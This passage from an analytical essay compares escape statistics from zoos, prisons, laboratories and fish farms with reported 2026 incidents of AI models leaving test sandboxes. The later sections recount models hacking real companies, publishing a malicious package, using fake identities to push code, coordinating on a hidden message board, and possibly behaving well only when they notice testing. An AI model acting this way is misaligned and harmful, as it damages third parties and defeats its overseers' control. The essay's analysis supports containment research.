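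For each escape, the register would record every contributing cause and whether anyone saw the animal get out. Two people from outside the zoo would classify each escape separately, and the register would publish how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on a third of the escapes, readers would know not to trust the reported share of lapses to within a few percentage points.

Such a register would need a lot of escapes. To estimate a share *p* to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, requires about

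*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.1²

cases, which is at most 96. At five escapes a year, the AZA's members would need 19 years to supply them. Apes and monkeys, which are the best comparison for a resourceful AI, made up 17 of the *Post*'s 134 escapes, so collecting 96 of theirs at that rate would take about 150 years. Zoos could shorten this a great deal by pooling their internal lists across countries and including animals that only got as far as a corridor. They would then have enough cases to compare apes with antelopes behind barriers that met the same standard, and to see whether the cleverer animals really do get out through sound barriers more often.

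## Whether the pattern holds for prisons, laboratories and fish farms

Zoos record too few escapes to compare clever animals with less clever ones. Other institutions confine occupants that differ much more in ability than an ape and an antelope do, and some of them have to report their failures. Prisoners are as able as their guards, farmed salmon have very little ingenuity, and bacteria have none. The published figures don't follow the order we would expect if the share of lapses depended mainly on the occupant's cleverness, with laboratories highest, fish farms nearly as high and prisons lowest.

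### Prisoners let out by mistake

Officials in England and Wales count four ways a prisoner can end up unlawfully at large. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) defines an *escape* as breaching the secure perimeter of a closed prison or getting beyond the control of escorting staff. Either counts only if the prisoner stays free for 15 minutes or commits an offence. A prisoner who *absconds* leaves without overcoming a physical barrier or evading direct supervision, which is possible only in open conditions. A *failure to return* means a prisoner on temporary release has not come back by midnight on the due date. In a *release in error*, staff free somebody who should have stayed in custody, and neither the prisoner nor a third party deliberately contributed to the mistake.

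The Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) gives these counts for the year to March 2026.

| Type | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Release in error | 192 | 57% |
| Abscond | 78 | 23% |
| Failure to return | 51 | 15% |
| Escape | 14 | 4% |

All 14 escapees got away from escorts rather than from inside a prison. Eleven of them escaped from contractors, who made 589,420 journeys that year and lost a prisoner about once in every 54,000. There have been no more than four escapes from inside prisons in any year since 2004–05.

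Absconds and failures to return don't count as lapses or breakouts, because the authorities chose to rely on trust instead of a barrier. Releases in error make up 192 of the other 206 cases, or 93%. The share of lapses may be higher, since an escort's carelessness could explain some of the 14 escapes.

For prisons, the definitions also count persuasion as a means of escape. If a prisoner gets out early by impersonating somebody else, officials record an escape, even though a member of staff opened the gate. A release in error is therefore a failure in which the prisoner's ingenuity played no part.

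In October 2025, staff at Chelmsford prison mistakenly released Hadush Kebatu, a sex offender whom an escort was due to collect for deportation. Owens (2026), in *Independent Review into Releases in Error*, found that Kebatu's papers included an escort record with the "Not for Release" box ticked, but also a release licence, apparently issued in case the deportation failed. His gate pass described the movement as a release. Kebatu did nothing to bring about the release, and he soon came back to the gate and told staff he believed he should have been collected. According to an internal investigation, they told him to go to the railway station. Police arrested him in London two days later.

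Owens also reviewed 35 cases in detail. The errors included miscalculated sentences, overlooked emails, court results that clerks recorded wrongly and confusion over names. One prison released a father instead of his son, who had the same name and case number. Owens attributes such errors partly to court and prison computer systems that don't exchange data, and to sentencing rules that keep changing.

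In 2024, a single mistake in an early-release scheme freed 38 prisoners. The scheme's exclusions had missed the repealed offence under which they were being held. As with the misconfiguration at Irregular, counting mistakes would give a different share from counting their consequences.

The share of lapses can also change a lot while prisoners' ability to escape stays the same. The House of Commons Library reports between 31 and 72 releases in error a year from 2006–07 to 2021–22, then 81, 115 and 262 in the next three years. Late reports have since raised the last figure to 312. There were 12 escapes that year, so releases in error made up 96% of the combined total. With only 54 releases in error, as in 2021–22, the share would have been 82%. The rise came from staff making more mistakes or noticing more of them, since prisoners are very unlikely to have become worse at escaping in those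 three years.

Even the higher figures are minimums, because officials learn of an error only when somebody notices it. At Owens's urging, they checked 386 releases that had appeared correct and found two errors, one of two days and one of five. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) lists 14,643 releases from sentences in the last quarter of 2025, or about 58,000 a year at that rate. If the sample's error rate of about 0.5% applied to all of them, about 300 errors a year would go unnoticed, but with only two errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 1,100. Owens and the Office for National Statistics also doubted that the sample was representative. Escapes from closed prisons are harder to miss than mistaken releases because they leave a cell unexpectedly empty, so better detection would probably raise the share of lapses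 further.

### Why so few prisoners break out

The English figures seem to support the view that lapses outnumber breakouts even when the occupant is as clever as the people in charge, but only weakly, because most prisoners never use their cleverness to try to get out. Prisoners went out on temporary licence 404,005 times in the year to March 2026 and failed to return 51 times, or about once in 7,900 releases. Many of those released were near the end of their sentences and had little to gain by running. Police quickly recapture most escapees, who then usually face prosecution and may go to a more secure prison.

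Some American federal prison camps have no fence. "Anybody can escape from any camp any minute of any day," the prison consultant Jack Donson said in a report carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Yet The Hill's *Federal prison camps see 29 inmates escape over 18 months* describes only 29 escapes. The Bureau of Prisons calls these inmates "walk-aways", and according to a Justice Department budget report, no federal prisoners had escaped. Most of them would probably count as absconds under the English definitions, so comparing the American 29 with the English 14 would be a mistake.

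Other American figures also show that prisoners mostly escape where it is easy to do so. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023) repeats an earlier finding that most people sentenced for federal escape offences had left a non-secure facility or failed to return from temporary release. In California, 24 of 600 men on early-release programmes walked away in 2018, while one prisoner escaped from inside a secure perimeter, according to Prison Legal News.

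Some inmates of open camps do use ingenuity, but to hide their absence. *Notification of Security Concerns at the Federal Bureau of Prisons Camp Locations* (Horowitz, 2021), a memo from the Justice Department's inspector general, describes four inmates who left a camp at Beaumont, Texas. Nobody noticed for more than 12 hours, despite three overnight counts. Newser's *DOJ Report* adds that the men may have put dummies in their beds or had other inmates pose as them, and that authorities believed they had previously gone out to buy contraband. Investigators of several camp escapes also found unlocked doors, faulty alarms and broken cameras. A register would probably list Beaumont as a lapse, but the inmates may have gained much more from the lapse by fooling the people who counted them.

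Prisons also sort inmates by risk. In England and Wales, Category A is for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous, and officials aim to make escape impossible for them. Two Category A prisoners have escaped in 29 years. Prisons may also move recaptured escapees to higher security. The low number of breakouts is therefore partly a result of matching security to the risk each prisoner poses.

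The Government of Canada's *Escapes from federal custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* found that most escapes were from minimum security and that the prisoners often had a history of escaping. In almost half of the cases, officials had placed the prisoner at a lower security level than the risk assessment recommended. This suggests that overruling the assessment is risky, unless officials did so just as often for prisoners who did not escape.

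### Microbes that never look for a way out

A bacterium can't test a barrier or wait for a careless moment. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report when people are exposed to human pathogens or toxins. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 confirmed incidents that affected 132 people. Laboratories could give several root causes for each incident.

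| Root cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Human factors (slips, mistakes and broken rules) | 62% |
| Standard operating procedures | 38% |
| Equipment | 34% |
| Training | 32% |
| Management and oversight | 28% |
| Communication | 25% |
| Other | 15% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because laboratories cited an average of 2.35 causes per incident. Human factors contributed to 62% of incidents but made up 26% of the 167 causes cited, so someone could report either figure as the share due to human error. The second row also mixes different failures. Some staff ignored a sound procedure, which is a lapse, while others followed a procedure that was wrong for the task, which is closer to a mismeasured barrier.

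Handling mistakes are common in other years and countries too. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) lists incidents with needles and other sharp objects as the most common type that year. In 2024, problems with procedures were more common than incidents with sharps. Tran and colleagues cite reviews from around the world in which procedural errors and sharps are common sources of laboratory-acquired infections.

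In most of these incidents, the pathogen passed an inner barrier and reached a member of staff, as Kumbuka did in the service corridor, but did not escape into the outside world. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, found that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 did not develop an infection. A leak into the surrounding town could have different causes from a needle-stick at the bench, because more barriers would have to fail.

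Still, the Canadian system records much that zoos don't. Laboratories have to investigate each exposure and send a follow-up report on its causes. They also report incidents without an exposure. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 355 of these among the 928 reports made between 2016 and 2022.

The main lesson from laboratories is that a high share of lapses can't prove that barriers would hold an intelligent occupant. In the earlier model of lapses plus breakouts, a laboratory has no breakouts, however weak its barriers, because microbes don't try to escape. A cabinet with a latch that a child could open would produce the same record as one with a sound lock. Suppose we start out thinking there is an even chance that a cabinet would hold a clever animal. Ten years of spills and needle-sticks are equally likely whether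 it would or not, so afterwards we should still think the chance is even.

### Fish that leave through torn nets

Structural failures accounted for more reported escapes from Norwegian fish farms than operators' mistakes did, which is awkward for people who expect mistakes to dominate. Norwegian farmers have to report escapes, and for years officials sorted the causes into structural failures (such as broken components), operating failures (such as mishandling a net) and outside causes. For 2001 to 2006, *A pan European valuation of the extent, causes and cost of escape* (Jackson et al., 2015) attributes 52% to structural failures, 31% to operating failures, and the rest to biological and other causes. For 2006 to 2009, The Fish Site's *Fish Escapes Primarily Caused by Equipment Failure* attributes 68% of escapes to structural failure and 8% to human error during operations.

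The most detailed analysis is *Kunnskap og metoder for å forebygge rømming*, a 2019 report by Føre, Thorvaldsen and colleagues from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. It covers 2010 to 2018, when farms reported 305 escapes involving 1.96 million salmon and rainbow trout. The researchers found that holes in nets caused 44% of the incidents they could analyse and 75% of the fish lost, and they also traced what contributed to the holes.

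| What contributed to the hole | Share of these incidents | Share of fish lost through holes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that keep the net in shape, and their chains and ropes | 22% | 47% |
| Main components, such as moorings, floating collars and the nets themselves | 24% | 22% |
| Extra equipment, such as net washers and pumps for dead fish | 19% | 17% |
| Outside factors, such as propellers and predators | 17% | 8% |
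| Unresolved | 18% | 6% |

The two columns differ because a few escapes were very large. The 22 largest made up 7% of incidents but 70% of the escaped fish, and nine of them happened during storms. Mistakes in handling fish, for example while counting lice, accounted for relatively many incidents but few of the escaped fish. Predators, the closest thing on a fish farm to an outside release, contributed to 8% of the incidents with holes, and those incidents accounted for 1% of the fish lost through holes.

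The structural failures are still not breakouts, because the salmon swim through holes they had no part in making. As with the lions' fence in Sydney, the damage could be due to a lapse in upkeep or a mismeasured barrier. The people in charge would be blameless only if the cause was a storm that nobody could reasonably have planned for.

The figures count against the narrower claim that most failures happen because somebody forgot to close something. The earlier comparison of doors and walls depends on a finished wall staying sound, but waves, chains and washing equipment wear down sea cages every day. Land-based tanks don't face this wear, and their failures look more like a zoo's unlocked gate. Føre and colleagues report that fish escaped from these tanks mainly through open drains with loose or missing guards, although some tanks cracked or collapsed.

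Equipment failures are also hard to separate from human error. If we count every hole linked to handling weights, to nets and net handling, to propellers or to net washers as an operating error, such errors account for about a third of the holes, whether we count incidents or fish. But some of those nets may have been defective. Jackson et al. note that a structural failure can result from a mistake in installing or operating the equipment. When Føre and colleagues interviewed employees about selected escapes, they found problems with training, staffing and planning that the official reports seldom mentioned.

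Fish farmers usually report the cause of an escape themselves, and they may prefer to blame a broken chain. *Causes and liabilities* (2009), from the environmental group Bellona, says that the group had reported farms to the police over serious escapes. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Norway's Directorate of Fisheries told *Fish Farmer* that every year escaped fish turn up that it can't link to any reported incident.

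On fish farms, the balance between structural and human causes of escape has changed over time. *The escape of fish from Norwegian fish farms* (2015) observes that human error became one of the main challenges after structural failures had decreased. As in a zoo with high walls, when fewer escapes have structural causes, human error accounts for a larger share of the rest, even if it is no more frequent than before.

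More recent reports suggest the answer still depends on whether one counts incidents or fish. In *Rømmingsåret 2025*, a presentation for the Directorate, Heen (2026) links the risk mainly to work operations but says technical faults caused several of the largest escapes. Reports peaked in September, when farmers also carried out the most treatments for lice. Each treatment is a little like opening an enclosure door, because staff have to move the nets and weights. The Directorate received 223 reports in 2025, up from 125 in 2023. Heen attributes this to greater awareness of the duty to report suspected escapes, so the increase doesn't show that farms became more careless.

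### Ability does not explain the differences

The table sets these records beside those of zoos.

| Setting | Occupant's ability | Who reports | Main recorded causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoos | Well below the keepers', but varied | Zoos, journalists and campaigners | Open doors, low walls and damaged mesh, without reliable shares |
| Prisons, England and Wales | Equal to the guards' | Prison staff | Releases in error, 93% of the total when combined with escapes |
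| Laboratories, Canada | None | Licensed laboratories, by law | Human factors, cited in 62% of exposures |
| Fish farms, Norway | Very little | Farmers, by law | Holes in nets, 44% of incidents and 75% of fish |

These percentages measure different things, so we can't rank the four settings precisely. But the contrasts are large enough to reject a simple rule that escapes are mostly lapses when the occupants are dull and mostly breakouts when they are clever. Prisoners are the cleverest of the four groups, yet prisons have the clearest record of staff mistakes. Salmon and bacteria do almost nothing to get out, but damaged equipment causes most salmon losses, while mistakes at the bench are a common cause of exposure to bacteria. The strength of the barrier, the wear on it and the choice of what to count seem to matter more than the occupant's ability.

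This weakens the inference from zoos to AI but doesn't establish the opposite. The laboratory figures show that a long list of lapses may be no evidence of how well a barrier would hold an able occupant. The prison figures better support the view that lapses will account for most escapes, because they show that prisons can hold people as clever as their guards and lose very few to breakouts. But most inmates don't try to leave, their records are known, and their abilities don't double every few months. Anyone who applies the prison figures to AI needs to show either that a developer's models are similarly unlikely to try to escape or that its barriers are similarly well matched to the models' abilities.

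It's also hard to tell from prison data how often escapes involve both staff carelessness and a prisoner's ingenuity. In a release in error, staff walk the prisoner to the gate, so the prisoner doesn't have to discover the mistake as an animal does by trying an unlatched gate. Escapes in which a prisoner noticed an unlocked door or a distracted escort are more relevant, but the annual counts don't separate them from escapes through properly secured barriers.

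### Comparing occupants behind the same barrier

To measure the effect of ability, researchers would need to compare different occupants behind the same barrier. The Canadian prisons come close to allowing this, because some inmates in minimum security had assessments that recommended a higher level. If these inmates made up 10% of the minimum-security population but half of its escapes, they would be nine times as likely to escape as the others. If they also made up half of the population, they would be no more likely to escape, and the assessments would not have predicted who escaped. To make the comparison possible, the government would need only to publish how many such placements it makes. The result would reflect willingness to escape as well as ability.

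In Bellona's figures on fish farm escapes from 2003 to 2006, "farm failure" accounts for 52% of escaped salmon and trout but 82% of escaped marine fish, mainly cod. Cod may do more than salmon to find or widen a hole, or cod farmers may have used worse nets. Keeping both species in identical cages would show which explanation is right.

The English prison service could help most easily, because it already commissions an investigation independent of the prison after every escape from prison. It could do the same for escapes from escorts, and publish whether each prisoner had exploited a mistake, overcome a sound restraint or done both. At the present rate, it would then have the 96 cases needed for a rough estimate in about seven years. Like zoos, it would also have to record failed attempts. Software testers can get an answer much sooner by running successive models in the same sandbox, with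 the same instructions and budget, and recording how each one gets out.

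## How AI test environments failed in 2026

Several AI models got out of their test environments in 2026 or acted outside the limits their testers intended. These incidents bear on the inference from zoos more directly than prisons or fish farms do, because they involve AI models contained by software. Human error explains most of the incidents. But one testing company was involved in more than half of them, so they provide much less independent evidence than the number of headlines suggests.

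### The open connection at Irregular

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching the records of past ones. By July 24 it had found three incidents, all in environments belonging to its contractor, Irregular. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. They had also been told that the machines were offline, which the companies mistakenly believed.

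The three incidents involved six runs. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's defences removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three victims by July 30, when it published its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

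Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. OpenAI says Irregular told it on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also exploited a real website during a test that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's disclosure had led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of a second OpenAI incident.

Meta confirmed on August 5 that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company. Meta said an error by its testing partner had put the model online, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* adds that the model changed the victim's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own safeguards and monitoring, as well as its decision to test with reduced guardrails.

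Google's case took the longest to become public. Willison (2026), a software developer who lists such incidents on his blog, quotes reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. Google knew about the intrusions in July but confirmed them only on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, so a count of incidents made in August would have missed them. Google said the hacks didn't warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

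### Why six in 141,006 is not an escape rate

An escape rate should be calculated only from runs in which a model was supposed to be offline and could have got out. The rate given earlier for Anthropic's first search, six runs in 141,006 or about one in 23,500, is instead based on all the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic hasn't published how many of those runs had the faulty connection. If 2,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.3%, about 70 times as high.

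The count of six also includes only break-ins at real organisations, which are rarer than escapes. It would exclude a model that found the connection, left the sandbox to look something up, and went back to its task.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the runs that its first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found no further incidents as serious. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell because the wider search included many transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer.

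The runs also differed in length, and the seven that went wrong each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model has less time to find an open connection in a short run, so a failure rate per hour would be easier to compare across tests.

Finally, we can't tell from the count how well a closed sandbox would have held these models. A model that is already online has no reason to try to break through a barrier, so, as with the bacteria in the Canadian laboratories, its record would be the same whether the barrier was strong or weak.

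### Anthropic's change of judgement

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were not mainly a failure of alignment (a fault in what the model was disposed to do). Its models had repeatedly described the systems they attacked as simulated, and the company accepted that they believed this. It withdrew much of that judgement on September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

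The change came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through its original run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model could read the signs but had explained them away during the run. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, and describes the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm as recklessness.

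The same method cast doubt on the most encouraging result from July, when the internal research model stopped its attack by itself. Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did better than its record suggested. It had known its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

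Under either judgement, the models got out through a connection that was open by mistake, so a register of causes would list a lapse. Only the explanation of why the open connection led to break-ins changed. People who think lapses and ingenuity multiply each other's effects would say that Irregular's mistake was one factor and the models' conduct was the other. The reruns come close to measuring the models' conduct, since they show how often a model exploits the same lapse when it gets another chance.

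The September assessment is more credible than the first because it is less flattering to Anthropic, but it is still the company's own. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get access similar to employees'. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December. Its October review of Anthropic's August risk report was separate and much less extensive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from the risk report and didn't have the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

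### Internet access that testers granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its models internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions since July 25, in 10 of 122 runs.

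In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The report attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine affected runs must all have been of Mythos 5.

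| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

This is the closest the 2026 record comes to comparing different animals behind the same fence, and the difference is large. But the evidence is weaker than nine against one suggests, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

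AISI insists that no model escaped its sandbox, which is correct in a narrow sense. The agents ran inside virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out of those. But the only barrier between the agents and the internet was an expectation that they would keep to the task. AISI says it had judged that risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. The expectation was therefore a mismeasured barrier, one that had been good enough for weaker models. The case also resembles absconding from an open prison, which the earlier figures counted as neither a lapse nor a breakout.

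XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why later models behaved better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that later models are better at noticing when people are testing them. If the second is right, good conduct in a simulation would be a poor guide to what these models would do after a real failure.

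### OpenAI's breakout and the warnings before it

The Hugging Face break-in is the only incident of the year in which models clearly broke through a closed barrier. They got out through unknown flaws in the package proxy. However, they had misused the same proxy several times before, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of that misuse. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account of August 26.

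| Date | What the models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a note for other agents in the proxy, starting a message board | Nobody is known to have noticed |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the proxy | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| June 26 | Agents took administrator control of the proxy | |
| June 27 | Agents probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders let the evaluation continue |
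| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity made the proxy fail | Responders took it offline, blocked the flaw they had found and withdrew a shared credential from new work |
| July 7 | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board | |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it |
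| July 19–21 | Agents took over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, link the two cases and disclose its part |

OpenAI had designed many research workloads to share one credential, and in June the agents combined it with a software flaw to become administrators. The July escape relied on other flaws and came after OpenAI had begun to withdraw the credential. The June events still mattered because OpenAI had left the proxy open long enough for a model to learn how to use it during training. OpenAI reports that the model mainly responsible was in training during the weeks when the message board and the internet were within reach, and that some forms of misuse became more common as training went on.

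Nobody responsible for the July 5 response understood what the message board meant, although a different team had seen it in May. Responders treated the June takeover as a security flaw in one program. They fixed the flaw, notified the program's maker and restarted the tests two days later. The models were back on the internet the next day. Saint Louis Zoo had made a similar choice when it reinforced the mesh that its bear had pulled apart, and the bear escaped again 16 days later.

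The escape was a breakout if we judge by what the July responders knew, because they had just repaired the proxy and had no reason to suspect the remaining flaws. But people at OpenAI had already seen these models get through the same proxy, so given what the company as a whole knew, it was a case of a mismeasured barrier. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is still reviewing how it handled the earlier signs. It acknowledges in its technical report that some of those signs could have prompted a faster response.

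The unsolved tasks in the evaluation, ExploitGym, may help explain why the models tried so hard. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

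Broken tasks contributed to the other incidents too. At Irregular, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model turned to the internet after failing to reach their fictional targets, and the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Setting a broken task is a human mistake even when every barrier is sound, like leaving an animal unfed, which gives it more reason to test its fence. Some breakouts may therefore start with a lapse unrelated to the barrier, and a register that covers only how the occupant got out would omit that lapse.

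### Kimi K3 and the discoveries of the autumn

The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became public in early August through Frontier Security, an American research firm, rather than through Moonshot. Asharq Al-Awsat's headline, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, describes a breakout. The testing environment was a sandbox that AISI had developed. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* reports that the sandbox was misconfigured, so it blocked some kinds of web traffic but left another route open. Robinson attributes the failure to an overly permissive allowlist, the list of connections that a sandbox permits. The failure was a lapse if the list was wrong by mistake, or a mismeasured barrier if its designers thought it was strict enough.

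The headline that Willison quotes about Gemini also uses the word "breakout", although Irregular had apparently left the connection open in that test. News stories about zoo escapes likewise tend to portray animals as escape artists, so counting breakouts from headlines would give a far higher total than counting them from investigators' reports.

More incidents came to light in September and October, mostly involving OpenAI agents with web access for research. Outside researchers found that such agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, and later reported an attack in May on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and found edits, heavy traffic and failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool. The AI Incident Database describes an OpenAI agent that, while researching public spending on medicines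 in June, got past repeated blocks into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service and wrote files to an internal server. No personal information is known to have been exposed. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had used outside websites in ways it hadn't intended, and the *New York Times* learned that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

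The operators of these agents had given them some access to the web and misjudged what they would do with it. Most of these cases are therefore closer to AISI's than to Irregular's, since the agents didn't escape from sealed sandboxes. The summer's disclosures were also incomplete. Some of this activity took place in May, and the public learned of it only after somebody outside the company went looking. METR (2026) is one of the few organisations to have reported a negative result. Its first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

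### The incidents by cause

The table lists the incidents in evaluations and leaves out the research agents.

| Incident | When it happened | Most likely cause | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular (four incidents) | From January | Lapse: machines left online | Anthropic, in searches prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's Gemini at Irregular (three companies) | May | Lapse: apparently the same | Not public; Google knew by July |
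| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Reported July 29 | Lapse: the same | Irregular |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular | Disclosed August 5 | Lapse: the same | Not public |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | July 25–28 | Mismeasured barrier: internet access granted on purpose | AISI's security team |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Reported in August | Lapse: permissive allowlist | Frontier Security |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | July 8–13 | Breakout: unknown software flaws | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

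There are 12 incidents if each of Anthropic's four incidents and each of Gemini's three victims is counted separately. Ten are lapses, one is a mismeasured barrier and one is a breakout. All but the breakout are procedural failures, or 92% of the total. Nine of the 12 happened at one company, however, so they are weaker evidence than the 92% suggests that most containment failures come from human error.

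### How one wrong setting spreads

A wrong network setting affects every run that uses it, unlike a forgotten bolt, which affects only one door. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within two or three days, so an early mistake can affect thousands of runs before anybody has read the results.

If zoo keepers lock doors 10,000 times a year and forget once in every 1,000, they will leave about ten doors open, scattered through the year. Now suppose a tester writes one settings file, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that leaves the test environment open, and uses it for 10,000 runs. The average is again ten open runs per file, but 999 files out of 1,000 produce none and the remaining one produces 10,000. A testing company could go years without an open run and be no more careful than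 the zoo. To learn how often its staff make mistakes, it would have to check many separate files, because more runs of the same file add no information.

Running many copies also makes rare behaviour likely to occur in at least one of them. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 30,000 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one incident. Someone who read 100 random transcripts would have only a 1% chance of seeing one, so reading a sample of transcripts is a much weaker check than testing the connection.

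Successful breakouts also spread by copying. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of others were doing the same. This shouldn't count as 700 breakouts, just as Irregular's mistake shouldn't count as a new lapse each time a model used it.

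### Counting clusters instead of incidents

The incidents fall into four clusters by underlying mistake or flaw: Irregular's open connection, AISI's decision to allow internet access, the allowlist around Kimi K3, and OpenAI's package proxy. Three of the four are procedural.

Four cases can't fix a percentage, but they can rule some out. Suppose we start by treating every possible share of procedural failures, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After seeing *s* procedural clusters among *n*, the weight on any share *p* is proportional to

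*p*<sup>*s*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *s*</sup>

With *s* = 3 and *n* = 4, the middle 90% of that weight covers true shares from 34% to 92%. The result also depends on decisions about what to count.

| How the cases are counted | Procedural | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four clusters | 3 of 4 | 34% to 92% |
| Leaving out AISI, as an open prison | 2 of 3 | 25% to 90% |
| Adding OpenAI's research agents as a fifth, procedural cluster | 4 of 5 | 42% to 94% |
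| Counting Irregular once for each of its four customers | 6 of 7 | 53% to 95% |
| Treating OpenAI's proxy as a mismeasured barrier | 4 of 4 | 55% to 99% |
| Counting all 12 incidents separately | 11 of 12 | 68% to 97% |

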